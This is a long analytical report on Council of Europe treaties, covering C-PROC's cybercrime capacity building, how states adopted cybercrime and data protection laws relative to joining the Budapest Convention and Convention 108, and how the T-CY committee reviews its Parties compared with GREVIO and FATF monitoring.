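In countries such as Kiribati, C-PROC's experts comment on draft laws and hold workshops for the officials writing them. After a law passes, the office trains police, prosecutors and judges, and helps national academies take over the courses. In 2025 it ran 294 activities with 47 staff. About 50 priority countries were eligible for a broad range of help, and some 90 others took part in at least one activity. It assisted reforms in Benin, Ghana, Malaysia, Mozambique, Peru and Zambia, among others. Its largest project serves 35 countries, and in the Pacific it has supported a handbook on putting cybercrime laws into practice (European Union's *PILON and GLACY-e drive regional efforts* (2026)).

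The seven projects running at the end of 2025 had a combined budget of €40.8 million, with each project lasting roughly three to seven years. Spread evenly over each project's lifetime, that is about €9.5 million a year, or some €32,000 per activity, which is cheap for a programme that reaches 140 countries.

Most of the money comes from outside the Council. Five of the seven projects, worth €28.8 million, are run jointly with the EU, and the Council's own budget covers a tenth of their cost. The EU therefore pays for nearly two-thirds of the whole programme. Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and several others support a sixth project, which also finances much of the T-CY's work. The seventh helps Ukraine with evidence of war crimes. Romania provides the offices rent-free. Relying on donors leaves C-PROC exposed to their politics. In January 2025 the United States told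 the Council that it was pausing its funding, and it lifted the pause six weeks later.

Any state can get the office's advice on a draft law, but the office gives other help first to Parties and to states invited to join. The Council of Europe's *Joining the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists this priority among the benefits of accession, and adds that companies seem more willing to cooperate with police from Parties. A government that has already legislated with the Council's advice therefore has another reason to join.

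By the Council's account, more than 50 countries have brought their laws into line with the convention thanks to C-PROC. That would be most of the growth in the top category, which has added 64 states since 2013. But the Council is assessing its own programme, and the office works mainly with governments that want to legislate. Some of them would have found another adviser, such as Australia, which also helped with Kiribati's bill. Chayes and Chayes would expect the poorest states to start late and catch up once somebody paid for drafting and training. Africa's move from six states to 34 fits that prediction, but Europe's record on investigative powers fits it less well.

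### Why powers and safeguards lag

Between 2013 and 2025, the number of states with the offences rose by 64 and the number with the powers rose by 54, so the gap between them grew from 20 states to 30. The number with the powers grew slightly faster in percentage terms because it started lower.

Creating an offence is easier than giving the police new powers. Parliament adds a few clauses to the penal code, and the new crime costs nothing until somebody prosecutes it. A power to intercept messages or search a remote server changes what the police may do to people who have committed no crime, and Article 15 requires conditions and safeguards for it. Supan lists these provisions among the causes of slow ratification, since they need time and a parliamentary majority. Ireland is the clearest example, because a modern interception law is the last thing it needs before it can ratify.

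The police can also manage for a while without the new powers, because a general search warrant often lets them seize a computer. Such a warrant works poorly when the evidence is a log that a company will delete within days. C-PROC adds that some governments hesitate to grant powers their officers don't know how to use, and that others pass a law but never issue the regulations it needs.

A shortage of skills cannot be the main explanation for the gap in Europe, where 46 of 48 states had the offences largely in place in 2025 but only 37 had the powers. At least eight of the other 11 are Parties, since only Russia, Belarus and Ireland are not. These Parties may comply through general law, which the inventory does not count. EU law may also have widened the gap, because the 2005 framework decision dealt with offences and did not give the police new powers to collect evidence. In Oceania, by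 contrast, nine states have the offences and nine have the powers. Several of them legislated late, and Kiribati, for example, passed a single act with a part for each.

Safeguards have spread even more slowly. In the least developed countries, UNCTAD (2022) found cybercrime laws in 70% and privacy laws in 48%. UNCTAD has also found no small island state in the Pacific with a full data protection law in force, although Vanuatu's parliament passed one in 2024. Foreign police need to know that an act is a crime in both countries, so they have a direct interest in which acts a partner country treats as crimes. They have less interest in how that partner treats its own suspects, unless their own courts or data protection rules require them to consider it.

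Advisers can influence how much protection a law contains, but the results differ even between neighbours that worked with the same office. Under Vanuatu's redrafted bill, an expert commissioner had to approve each warrant application before it reached a judge, and the applicant had to justify the warrant's scope and duration. According to the Council's profile of Kiribati, the safeguards section of the country's act deals with the treatment of children, and the only other privacy protection in national law is a constitutional article on the home and other property.

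## Data protection laws before and after joining

A state can apply to join the Budapest Convention with only a draft law. Convention 108 is stricter, because Article 4 requires each Party to have put the treaty's principles into its domestic law by the day the treaty takes effect for it. Legislation will therefore almost always come before membership, whether or not the treaty influenced it. The time each state waited between its law and its accession, and the reasons governments gave for joining, are better evidence of influence.

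### Why the law comes first

The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981) explains the deadline. The convention was not designed to be self-executing, so individuals cannot derive rights from the treaty alone. Protection has to come from national law, and a Party that ratified first and legislated later would leave a "legal vacuum" in between. Binding regulations and administrative guidelines count as well as statutes, but voluntary codes of conduct are not enough by themselves.

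States with incomplete laws can still join if they declare that they will not apply the convention to certain files. According to the Dutch register's entry for the convention, Andorra's list included data on state security and the investigation of crime. Article 3 allows such exclusions only for files that national law does not yet protect, so a state has to shorten its list as its law covers more files.

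A government that passes a data protection law in order to join the convention should ratify soon afterwards, so one that joins a decade after passing its law almost certainly passed it for other reasons. A short gap is less conclusive, because something else may have prompted both the law and the accession.

### Laws in Europe before and after 1981

When the convention opened for signature in January 1981, seven Council members already had general data protection laws: Austria, Denmark, France, Luxembourg, Norway, Sweden and West Germany. Several others had bills well advanced. The drafters took their principles from two resolutions that the Committee of Ministers had adopted in 1973 and 1974, and noted that existing national laws contained very similar provisions. For these seven states, the convention codified what they were already doing. The resolutions were not binding but may have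 contributed to these laws, except Sweden's, which parliament passed in May 1973, four months before the first resolution.

Britain was not among the seven. It signed the convention in 1981, passed its first Data Protection Act in 1984 and ratified in 1987. Parliament passed the act largely so that Britain could ratify, which makes this one of the stronger examples of the treaty's influence. But the motive was partly commercial. Some countries had begun to require licences for exporting personal data, to stop companies from moving their files to "data havens" with weak laws, and British firms did not want to lose access to data from those countries.

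Spain's case shows that meeting the deadline depended on a state's goodwill. Its ratification in 1984 was one of the five that brought the convention into force in October 1985, yet it had no general data protection law until 1992. In 1986 a Spaniard asked the authorities whether they held computer files on him, and sued when they did not answer. The Constitutional Court ruled in his favour in 1993, using the convention to interpret the privacy guarantee in Spain's constitution. The treaty was therefore of some use to a litigant after parliament missed the deadline, much as Simmons's theory predicts, although he waited seven years for the ruling.

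Turkey's parliament passed a data protection law in March 2016, and Turkey ratified the treaty on 2 May, 35 years after signing it. The EU had made such a law a condition of visa-free travel for Turkish citizens, and in March it offered to lift the visa requirement by the end of June if Turkey met all its conditions. Although the law came shortly before ratification, the EU's offer is a likelier cause than the treaty, because Turkey had gone decades after signing without passing such a law. In May the European Commission listed data protection among the conditions that Turkey still had not met.

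### Eight states from outside Europe

The non-European Parties are a better test of the convention's effect because none of them was a candidate for EU membership. The EU still had some influence over them through its adequacy decisions, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data well enough for companies to send it there freely.

| State | First general law | EU adequacy decision | Bound by Convention 108 | Years from law to convention |
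|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uruguay | 2008 | 2012 | 2013 | 5 |
| Mauritius | 2004 | None | 2016 | 12 |
| Senegal | 2008 | None | 2016 | 8 |
| Tunisia | 2004 | None | 2017 | 13 |
| Cabo Verde | 2001 | None | 2018 | 17 |
| Mexico | 2010 | None | 2018 | 8 |
| Argentina | 2000 | 2003 | 2019 | 19 |
| Morocco | 2009 | None | 2019 | 10 |

The shortest gap is five years and the average is more than eleven. The Council's admissions policy made such gaps likely by selecting states that already had data protection laws. In 2008 the convention's Consultative Committee, where the Parties meet, recommended admitting non-members with legislation already in line with the treaty, and the ministers' deputies agreed to consider requests on that basis. Five of the eight had passed data protection laws by then.

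Mexico comes closest to an exception. According to the law-firm guide Chambers (2020), its law for companies took effect in July 2010 and its law for public authorities in January 2017. The government applied to join on 25 August 2017 (Council of Europe, *Opinion on the Request for Accession by the United Mexican States*, 2017). The second law might have been preparation for membership, although a 2014 constitutional amendment had already required it. Argentina told the Council of Europe that in 2016 its regulator had begun work on replacing the 2000 law, the year before the Committee of Ministers agreed to invite Argentina to join.

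In *Décret n° 2016-755* (2016), Senegal's government explained to parliament why it wanted to join the data protection convention. The foreign ministry stated that the country's 2008 law already met the commitments that ratification would bring. It wanted legal cooperation against data abuse, technical help from other countries' regulators, and a place on the list of states with adequate protection, apparently meaning the EU's. It also hoped to keep companies handling data in Senegal in business and protect the jobs they provided. Senegal joined in 2016 and ten years later is still not on the EU's list.

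The Mauritian application shows what the entry check involved. In the Council of Europe's *Draft Opinion on the Request for Accession of the Government of Mauritius* (2014), the Consultative Committee reviewed the country's data protection act article by article and found it broadly in line with the convention, but with serious faults. The definition of personal data left out data about people who were identifiable but not yet identified. The Prime Minister's opinion could be enough to exempt data from every provision of the act on national security grounds, and the committee objected that a democratic society should not rest such exemptions on one person's opinion. The act also did not make clear how the regulator was appointed, which left its independence in doubt.

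The committee nevertheless recommended an invitation, and asked Mauritius to correct the faults "in the future". An applicant has most reason to amend its law before it is admitted, and Convention 108 gives the committee no power to review a state afterwards. Mauritius did replace the act in 2017, a year after joining. The new act covers identifiable people and declares the regulator independent, but still lets the Prime Minister exempt data on grounds of national security. It is hard to tell whether the committee prompted the improvements, because Mauritius was also aligning its law with the EU's new General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has similar provisions on both points.

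### How many countries have legislated

Graham Greenleaf, an Australian law professor, has published a global survey of data privacy laws every two years since 2011. *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws* (Greenleaf, 2025) dates each country's first law. Sweden passed the earliest. Since then, an average of 3.3 countries a year have passed their first law, and since 2020 the average has been 5.4. Greenleaf (2025) later raised the total to 174 on social media by adding Djibouti and Gambia, though Gambia's bill still needed the president's assent. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, separately counts data protection frameworks in 179 of 240 jurisdictions, which include territories as well as states (*Notes on the updated global privacy law and DPA directory*).

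At least 119 of Greenleaf's 174 countries (68%) have passed data protection laws without joining Convention 108, which has 55 Parties. Like the cybercrime inventory, Greenleaf's total is generous. It includes laws that cover only companies, such as Singapore's, or only government, such as Yemen's. The total is also a poor guide to the laws' quality. Greenleaf counts Malaysia, though its act did not come into force until 2013 and he still considers it a poor law after the 2024 reforms.

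Greenleaf argues that most of these laws follow European models. In 2012 he checked laws outside Europe for ten features that distinguish European standards from the looser OECD guidelines. The average law had about seven of them. In 2025 he wrote that the GDPR's influence "still dominates". The American research group CEPA attributes the copying partly to concerns that other countries share with Europe and partly to their wish to keep data flowing.

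His ten features come from both the EU's rules and Convention 108, so we cannot tell from a high score which of the two a parliament drew on. For some features, the dates help to identify the source. The convention gave special protection to data on health or religion in 1981, fourteen years before the EU's first data protection directive. But the directive required an independent regulator and restricted data exports to countries with weak protection in 1995, and the Council added both to its treaty only in 2001, through an additional protocol. A law with those two features is more likely to be based on the EU's rules.

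More recent changes support the same conclusion. In another survey, *Global data privacy laws 2025*, Greenleaf (2025) concluded for the first time that revisions of existing laws had become more important than new laws. Albania, for example, replaced its 2008 act in December 2024 and stated that the new act was aligned with the GDPR. Convention 108+ would impose similar requirements, but it cannot oblige any state to meet them until it enters into force.

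### The pull of the EU market

The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, restricts sending personal data out of the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The European Commission can lift the restriction for a country by adopting an adequacy decision. Uruguay has one, so a French company can send its payroll files to a contractor there almost as easily as to one in Lyon. To use a contractor in Senegal, which has no adequacy decision, the company normally has to sign standard clauses approved by the Commission and check that Senegalese law would not undermine them.

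France and Senegal are both Parties to Convention 108, whose Article 12 is supposed to let data move freely between them. Its exceptions cover only particular categories of data and transfers that pass through a Party on their way to a non-Party. The GDPR does not exempt transfers to other Parties from its own restrictions, so Article 12 helps an African member much less than its text suggests. Convention 108+ settles the conflict in the EU's favour by letting states with common regional rules apply those rules to transfers.

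Joining the convention can help a country obtain an adequacy decision. Under Recital 105 of the GDPR, the Commission should take into account a country's accession to Convention 108 and its additional protocol. Recitals explain a law but do not themselves create duties. The binding text, Article 45, lists more factors for the Commission to consider, including the rule of law, intelligence agencies' access to data and the regulator's independence.

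Joining the convention seems to have little effect on whether a state gets an adequacy decision from the European Commission. Thirty of the 55 Parties apply the GDPR. Of the other 25, five had an adequacy decision at the end of 2025: Andorra, Argentina, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Uruguay. The 20 without one included Turkey, Ukraine, Serbia, Russia and the remaining six states in the table. Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea had decisions without being Parties. Argentina got its decision 16 years before it joined the convention, and Uruguay got its decision the year before it joined. *Global data privacy 2025* (Greenleaf, 2025) reports that the Commission finished reviewing 11 older decisions in January 2024 and kept them all, including Argentina's and Uruguay's.

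### What happened when the United States lost access

The United States had an observer on the committee that drafted Convention 108 but has never joined the convention. It has changed its rules twice, each time after the EU's highest court struck down an arrangement that made it easy to send European data there. In 2013 Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to Ireland's regulator that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where Edward Snowden's leaks had shown that intelligence agencies could obtain it. In October 2015 the Court of Justice of the EU struck down Safe Harbour, the Commission decision that had allowed American companies to receive European data if they promised to follow certain principles. The court held that a foreign country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's.

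Within a year, Congress had let citizens of designated countries sue American agencies over some misuses of their data, and the State Department had appointed an ombudsperson to hear complaints about surveillance. The Commission then approved a successor, Privacy Shield. In July 2020 the court struck that down too, because American surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary and the ombudsperson could not bind the intelligence agencies. Companies were left with contractual clauses that might not be legally sufficient, and in 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion for relying on them.

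In October 2022, President Biden signed an executive order that limited electronic surveillance to what was necessary and proportionate and set up a review court whose decisions bind the agencies. The European Commission issued a new adequacy decision in July 2023, covering companies that sign up to its rules. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the decision in September 2025.

Losing access to a market thus changed how the United States supervised its intelligence agencies. Convention 108 could not have done this, because the United States is not a party to it. But the change was narrow. Congress has not passed a general privacy law for companies, and a later president can revoke the executive order. The Council of Europe's committees also cannot annul decisions or fine companies, as the court and regulators in the Schrems cases could.

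### Regulators where the pull is weaker

Mexico is a good test of the convention's own effect, because most of its trade is with the United States and it has no adequacy decision. The 1981 text requires a Party to name an authority for cooperation with other Parties, but not to have a regulator. The additional protocol, which Mexico joined on the same day as the convention, requires a regulator that acts "in complete independence". Mexico already had such a body, the INAI, when it joined. In 2025, while a Party to the convention, it abolished the INAI and gave its data protection work to a government ministry.

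Results elsewhere are mixed. Morocco's regulator imposed a moratorium on facial recognition in 2019, the year the country joined, so it was willing to hold back a technology that police forces and companies wanted. Uruguay's regulator sits within an agency of the president's office, but the European Commission still considers the country's protection adequate. In Turkey the president appoints four of the nine members of the regulator's board, and the law exempts much of what the police and intelligence services do. All three states are Parties, so membership does not explain these differences.

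The convention may have helped in less visible ways, by putting regulators in contact with one another. They meet on its committee, and Article 13 lets them ask one another for information about a particular computer system. Senegal listed this kind of help among its reasons for joining. A regulator with few staff could gain a good deal from it, but nobody seems to have measured how often regulators use the article, and most would have met anyway through their own international networks.

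### The case that the convention only followed

These dates support the criticism that Convention 108 followed laws that states had passed for other reasons. Seven European states passed data protection laws before it existed, eight others did so years before they joined it, and most countries with such a law have never joined. Where a law came shortly before ratification, as in Turkey and among the states that joined the EU in 2004, the EU was pressing for it at the same time.

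The Council of Europe replies that its 1981 treaty supplied the principles. Its explanatory report on Convention 108+ calls that treaty the foundation for international data protection law in over 40 European countries and credits it with influence far beyond Europe. Part of this is well supported. While the Council was drafting the treaty, the Commission of the European Communities, the EU's predecessor, decided to wait for the result before acting. The preamble to the EU's 1995 directive stated that its principles "give substance to and amplify" those of the convention. The GDPR replaced the directive and kept its main principles, and parliaments on other continents then borrowed from the GDPR. A country that has never considered joining the Council's treaty may therefore have a law that requires companies to collect data fairly and for specified purposes, in words close to those of the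 treaty's Article 5.

The 1981 convention drew on the resolutions of the 1970s and on national laws such as Sweden's. Without it, the EU could have worked from those, or from the OECD's 1980 guidelines, which were prepared in close contact with the Council's drafters. The principles would probably have spread anyway, with somewhat less uniform wording. The convention's most distinctive contribution was to turn them into binding obligations among states early enough for the EU to build on them. The EU's rules on data transfers then gave other countries a commercial reason to copy EU law.

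## What the committees' reviews of member states found

The T-CY, the committee of the Parties to the Budapest Convention, is the only body that regularly checks whether they carry out the treaty. In 2012 it found gaps in the laws of nearly half the members it reviewed. Spain, which had one of the worst results, later changed its law. In its latest review, from December 2024, the committee marked down only eight of 74 Parties. Laws had probably improved since 2012, but the committee had also changed what it assessed.

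### How the cybercrime committee checks its members

The cybercrime convention sets up no monitoring procedure. Article 46 obliges the Parties only to consult one another periodically, "as appropriate", about how the treaty is working and whether to amend it. They first met as a committee in March 2006, and in November 2011 the committee decided on its own initiative to examine how each Party had carried out the convention. The committee's own rules of procedure commit the Parties to answering its questionnaires.

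Each review covers a few articles of the convention. The plenary adopts a questionnaire, and each Party's representative collects answers from ministries, police and prosecutors. The Bureau, made up of the members who lead the committee, then drafts an assessment of every Party with help from the Council's staff. In 2015 the Bureau's nine members were mostly prosecutors and justice officials. Parties comment on the draft, including the passages about themselves, and the plenary adopts the final text. According to the Council of Europe's *T-CY Plenaries*, the committee meets in closed session but publishes the reports it adopts. The committee usually gives Parties 18 months to report what they have changed.

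None of these steps involves a visit to the country. The committee does send delegations abroad, but to encourage countries to join the convention. The Council of Europe's *14th Plenary Abridged meeting report* (2015) records a decision to visit Chile, Costa Rica, Greece, Ireland, the Philippines and Sweden to speed up their entry into the convention and its first protocol.

The Council of Europe's *T-CY assessments* (2025), a set of slides for the committee's members, lists four reviews:

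| Subject | Articles | Report | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving data | 16, 17, 29 and 30 | December 2012 | June 2015 |
| Requests for evidence from abroad | Mainly 31 | December 2014 | November 2017 |
| Penalties for offenders | 13 | 2017 | None listed |
| Searching computers and seizing data | 19 | December 2024 | Report planned for mid-2027 |

The committee started no new review between 2015 and 2022, and spent much of that time drafting the Second Additional Protocol.

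### Preserving data

The 2012 review covered the power that the police in the hospital example need most, which is to order a company not to delete its logs. The committee asked whether national law let the authorities quickly freeze any kind of data, held by any person or company, in connection with any crime, and whether they had ever used this power. The Council of Europe's *Mise en œuvre des dispositions de la Convention de Budapest* (2013), the French edition of the report, shows that 31 of the 33 Parties replied, all except Denmark and Iceland.

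The committee found that 20 of those 31 Parties complied with the duty to preserve data for domestic investigations, eight complied partly, and Armenia, Spain and Ukraine did not comply. The review also covered preservation at the request of foreign police and the quick release of enough traffic data to trace a message through several companies. Fifteen Parties fell short on at least one of the four articles.

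Only about half the Parties had a law specifically on preservation. The committee accepted search warrants and production orders as substitutes if they worked quickly for every kind of crime and every holder of data. It did not accept data retention laws, which many European states had passed because of an EU directive. These laws require phone and internet companies to keep records of all their customers' traffic for a fixed period. They do not cover the content of messages or data held by anyone else, and some states let the police use the records only for serious crimes.

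The committee concluded that Parties made far too little use of these powers. American investigators sent several thousand preservation requests a year, and one section of the US Justice Department handled hundreds from abroad, usually within a day. Slovenia had received two or three foreign requests and had never sent one. The committee marked Macedonia compliant on preservation, both at home and for foreign police, although it had neither sent nor received a request. Macedonia's law allowed preservation, but nobody had tested whether the system worked.

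The committee planned to check progress by mid-2014 but adopted its follow-up a year late, according to the Council of Europe's *13th Plenary Abridged meeting report* (2015). At the same meeting it adopted a supplementary report on Parties that had taken no part in 2012. Six months later it was still waiting for information from Malta and Panama.

### Did the review change Spain's law?

Spain is the best test of whether a review can change a law, because it failed on all four articles and the committee recorded what happened next. In 2012, two years after becoming a Party, Spain had a retention law but no power to order preservation or act on a foreign request for it, so the committee marked it non-compliant. In December 2015 the committee noted that a new Spanish law was about to take effect and would bring the country into line with all four articles.

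The law, Organic Law 13/2015, rewrote much of the code of criminal procedure. It lets the police or prosecutors order anyone to preserve specified data for 90 days, which can be extended to at most 180. The legislators stated in the preamble that they had taken Article 16 of the convention as their reference, which is unusually direct evidence that the treaty influenced the wording.

It is less clear whether the review caused the reform, because Spain would probably have rewritten its surveillance rules even without it. The committee had noted in 2012 that Spain was reportedly considering a revision of the code. The new law also covered phone tapping, hidden microphones and searches of computers, and its preamble mentions a 2014 judgment in which the Constitutional Court criticised the lack of a legal basis for some police recordings. The convention supplied the model for the preservation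 order, and the committee's poor assessment gave Spanish officials a reason to include one in the new code.

This fits the account of Chayes and Chayes, in which states explain their failures to one another and then correct them. But Spain took three years from the report, and five from its entry into the treaty, to make the correction, and not every state that had fallen short responded in the same way. Hungary, which the committee had found only partly compliant on foreign preservation requests in 2012, was still not fully compliant in 2017. Ukraine, which had failed on all four articles, did not answer the committee's 2017 follow-up on requests for evidence.

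### Requests for evidence from abroad

Once a company has preserved its logs, foreign police usually need mutual legal assistance to obtain them, a formal procedure in which one state's authorities collect evidence for another's. The 2012 replies suggested that investigators rarely asked for preservation partly because this procedure was so cumbersome, so the committee reviewed it next. In December 2014 the committee adopted 24 recommendations, including more staff with technical knowledge, electronic transmission of requests, emergency procedures and statistics on how efficiently states handle requests.

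The Council of Europe's *Assessment report on Mutual Legal Assistance* (2017) covers progress on the first 18 of the committee's 24 recommendations. The other six concerned matters for a possible new protocol. Only 18 Parties had answered the committee's questions by the first deadline, in October 2016. After two extensions, 41 of the convention's roughly 55 Parties had answered, along with one observer state.

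The answers on the quality of requests show the weakness of self-reporting. Thirty-three states told the committee they already made sure their requests were specific and complete, but states that receive requests complained that many lacked essential facts, sometimes even the sender's contact details. Since the same states send and receive requests, many of those 33 must have been wrong about their own work. The committee remarked that the replies sometimes gave "a rather optimistic picture".

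Parties were more candid when the committee asked how long they preserved data than when it asked about quality, which they could answer with reassurance. Other states can check a reported period against their own cases. Article 29 requires a state to preserve data for a foreign partner for at least 60 days, so that the partner has time to send its formal request. Turkey reported a period of 40 days, Moldova one month, and Latvia 30 days, extendable to 90. The committee advised that any period below 90 days was impractical without at least one renewal.

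Statistics would be an even better check. Twenty-two states could produce figures on requests involving electronic data, but in 2017 the committee was still asking them to share those figures. Eight others, including France, Israel and Norway, told the committee they had no such statistics or could not compile them.

The review led to some practical changes. The Czech Republic told the committee it intended to withdraw a reservation that let it refuse some preservation requests when the act was not a crime in both countries. C-PROC helped draft standard forms for preservation requests, which Georgia and Moldova tried out. The committee also recommended that the negotiators of the Second Additional Protocol consider provisions on emergencies. The finished protocol contains them but is not yet in force.

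### Penalties for offenders

The committee's review of Article 13 examined whether national courts punish cybercrime with penalties that are effective, proportionate and dissuasive. It sent out questions in 2015, and 46 Parties and observers had replied by December. The maximum sentence in a statute is a poor guide to what offenders receive, so the committee pressed its members for statistics and court rulings, and told the Bureau it could work with a research institution on the analysis. This could have produced evidence about practice as well as law. The report reached the plenary in June 2017, and the Council's list of later meetings shows no follow-up.

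### Searching computers and seizing data

The first four paragraphs of Article 19 require each Party to let its authorities search a computer, quickly extend the search to another system on its territory, seize or copy the data, and order people who know the system to help. The fifth requires these powers to cover all crimes involving electronic evidence (Article 14) and to be subject to human rights safeguards (Article 15).

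The committee sent its questionnaire to the Parties on 2 December 2022 and asked for answers by 1 March 2023. The Council of Europe's *Assessing Article 19 Budapest Convention on the search and seizure* (2024) lists when each reply arrived. Of the 68 Parties at the start of the review, 15 (22%) met the deadline, and another 20 replied before the end of March. The United Kingdom's answer is dated June 2024, 15 months late, and San Marino's arrived that August. Seven states that joined in the meantime also took part, bringing the total to 75. Tunisia sent only a partial reply, so the committee assessed 74. It adopted the report on 12 December 2024.

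The results look very good. Across the first four paragraphs, the committee marked a duty as "not implemented" only four times. Cameroon lacked the power to extend a search, and Cyprus, Greece and Romania, which hosts C-PROC, lacked the power to make people help. The committee left four entries blank for Cameroon, Kiribati and Nigeria, which had not yet given it the clarifications it needed. On the fifth paragraph, it judged 70 Parties "in line" and four (Albania, Andorra, Israel and Latvia) only "partially in line".

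The committee marked down 15 of the 31 Parties it reviewed in 2012 (48%) and eight of 74 (11%) in the 2024 review, but the two figures do not measure the same thing. In 2012 it graded each Party as compliant, partly compliant or non-compliant on every article. For the first four paragraphs, the summary of the 2024 review records only whether a Party used general powers, such as an ordinary search warrant, powers written specifically for computer data, or both. *CoE Report on Search and Seizure of Stored Computer Data* (Wahl, 2025) describes the review in the same terms. The convention allows either approach, so these labels are not grades. Twelve Parties, including Spain, France and Senegal, have specific powers for all four paragraphs, and 13, including Denmark, Estonia and Chile, rely on general ones throughout.

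A Party can therefore lack part of what a paragraph requires and still get no bad mark in the summary. The third paragraph requires a power to remove data from a searched computer or make it inaccessible. Without that power, the police might have to return a computer to an offender with child abuse images still on it. The committee concluded that most Parties "did not clearly have" the power, yet it marked none as failing to implement the paragraph. On the duty to help investigators, its written conclusions are also much harsher than its summary. Some Parties could compel only one or two categories of people to help, and the committee called for urgent changes to their laws, although it had marked only three Parties as lacking the power to compel help.

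C-PROC's inventory is stricter on investigative powers and leaves out at least eight European Parties. The country's entry, or the conclusions at the end, are therefore more useful than the summary table for judging how well a Party's law works.

### Safeguards that nobody failed

The committee cited Article 14 for all four Parties that it marked only "partially in line" on the fifth paragraph, which means that their search powers did not clearly extend to every kind of crime. It marked no Party down under Article 15, which covers human rights safeguards.

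All 74 Parties told the committee that their law contained safeguards, though some gave very little detail. Montenegro's entry refers to its constitution, its code of criminal procedure and supervision by a judge. Panama said it had no safeguards "expressly provided for such measures" and relied on its general rules, under which a prosecutor who seizes stored data must show a judge within ten days that the seizure was justified. Peru's answer did not specifically address digital evidence, but the committee judged all three countries in line with the convention.

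The committee could not tell from the answers how well each state's rules protect people. General rules can protect people well, and Panama's ten-day check may be stricter in practice than a long list of principles that nobody applies. The committee had no reports from defence lawyers, data protection regulators or campaign groups, and it read the replies of Argentina, Colombia and Panama in machine translation. Courts have found violations in states that it marked "in line". The committee acknowledged that some Parties had answered with broad descriptions of their constitutions and others with lists of defendants' rights, and suggested further work on how Parties implement Article 15.

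Self-reported marks are still informative in some respects. A government that admits it lacks a power is probably telling the truth, since it gains nothing by lying. A government that claims to have one must name the provision, which a foreign lawyer can look up. The answers are least informative about what authorities do in practice. Several Parties told the committee that their authorities rarely or never used some of the powers, and most Parties had difficulty explaining which rule required them to keep seized data intact. Some governments seemed reluctant to say whether police may search a computer when they don't know what country it is in.

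The Parties also review themselves, since every Party being assessed has a seat in the plenary that adopts the report. This might make peer pressure more effective, because officials who meet twice a year and need one another's help have reason to take criticism seriously. They also have reason to go easy on each other. There is no record of governments bargaining over their assessments, but a committee of 75 that graded everyone leniently would produce a table much like this one.

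### A follow-up without secure funding

The 2024 report contains 16 recommendations for national authorities, and the committee asked for updates on progress within 18 months. The Council of Europe's *Questionnaire on follow up given by Parties to Recommendations* (2025) has a blank space for each recommendation, where governments describe what they have done. Replies were due by 30 June 2026. Early that month, the committee was still urging Parties to reply and reminded them that its rules required comprehensive answers. The Bureau was to present a first summary at the plenary scheduled for 12 and 13 October 2026 and a full draft in time for the June 2027 meeting.

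The committee's project funding, which also pays for its plenary meetings, runs out by January 2027. The Council of Europe reported in June that without new contributions, the committee would have to use the October meeting to consider other ways of working.

In 2013 the committee decided to ask members for voluntary payments, and in December 2015 it could schedule its next two meetings only "subject to funding". The convention does not provide for reviews, so it creates no budget for them. A government that does not want to answer questions about its police powers can therefore contribute nothing and reply late, which weakens the system without breaching the treaty.

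### Data protection: a committee that does not grade

Convention 108's committee, which has existed since the 1980s, has never had a comparable system for grading its members. It checks applicants, as it did with Mauritius, but not states that have already joined. When Mexico abolished its independent regulator in 2025, no review was under way that would have required other Parties to consider the change.

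Convention 108+ would fill this gap. Article 4 would require each Party to let a new committee evaluate how effective its measures are, and to contribute actively to the evaluation. The committee would set its own procedure, based on objective criteria.

This is a stronger basis than the T-CY has. The treaty would require Parties to undergo evaluation, so a Party that refused to cooperate would breach it. Effectiveness is also a more demanding test than the existence of a law, and a committee that assessed it seriously would have to ask how many complaints a regulator resolves and whether public authorities obey its decisions. But the evaluations cannot begin until the treaty is in force, and they could lead only to recommendations.

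### Reviews by independent experts

The Council of Europe has a more intrusive monitoring system in its convention on violence against women, the Istanbul Convention, which opened for signature in 2011. The treaty creates a group of independent experts, GREVIO, to monitor the Parties. A government first answers a questionnaire, as in the T-CY. The experts can then take evidence from women's organisations and national human rights bodies, and visit the country to meet officials and people who run shelters. The experts, rather than the governments, write the findings, which are published with the government's comments. A separate committee of the Parties may then recommend action based on the report.

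These differences address the main weaknesses of the T-CY's method. A visitor can ask a police officer how often she uses a power, and a shelter manager can contradict a ministry. In its 2017 report on Denmark, GREVIO urged the government to define rape by lack of consent, and the Danish parliament did so in December 2020. As in Spain, the review was only part of the cause, because Danish campaigners had been demanding the same reform. The experts gave the campaigners an authoritative document to cite, which is the mechanism Simmons describes.

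However, independent experts cannot keep a government in a treaty. Turkey withdrew from the Istanbul Convention in 2021, saying that others had used it to promote the acceptance of homosexuality, and the treaty imposed no penalty. Monitoring by independent experts also costs more than a questionnaire, and a committee that struggles to pay for its own meetings could not easily afford to visit more than 80 countries.

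### Reviews with financial consequences

Governments take reviews of their money-laundering rules more seriously, although the standards used in those reviews are not a treaty. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a body of governments that the G7 created in 1989, publishes 40 recommendations on preventing money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Assessors from other countries visit each state and interview officials, banks and prosecutors. They give separate grades for the law and for its results, such as how well a country investigates money laundering and confiscates criminal profits. A Council of Europe committee, MONEYVAL, reviews European states that do not belong to the FATF in the same way.

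The FATF can put a country with serious weaknesses on a public list. Countries on its "grey list" have agreed to correct those weaknesses under closer monitoring, while the FATF calls for stronger measures against countries on its "black list". After a critical MONEYVAL assessment in 2019, the FATF put Malta on the grey list in June 2021. Malta's government tightened enforcement, and the FATF removed the country from the list a year later.

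The political scientist Julia Morse estimates that countries listed by the FATF brought their laws on terrorist financing up to its standard faster than comparable unlisted countries. Her explanation, which she calls "unofficial market enforcement" in her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*, is that banks and investors treat the list as a warning, so customers in a listed country face delays, extra checks and higher costs, and then press their government to act. Because the FATF lists countries with weak laws, which have the most room to improve, Morse has to separate the effect of the list from the effect of starting far behind.

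Downs and colleagues would count such costs as enforcement, even though no treaty provides for them. The T-CY has nothing similar. If the committee gave a Party a bad mark, no bank would charge that country's companies more, and foreign police would still want its help. They might even need it more, because a country with weak powers is a good place for offenders to rent servers. Partners may respond more slowly to a Party that neglects their requests, but they would learn of the neglect from their own cases, not from the committee's table.

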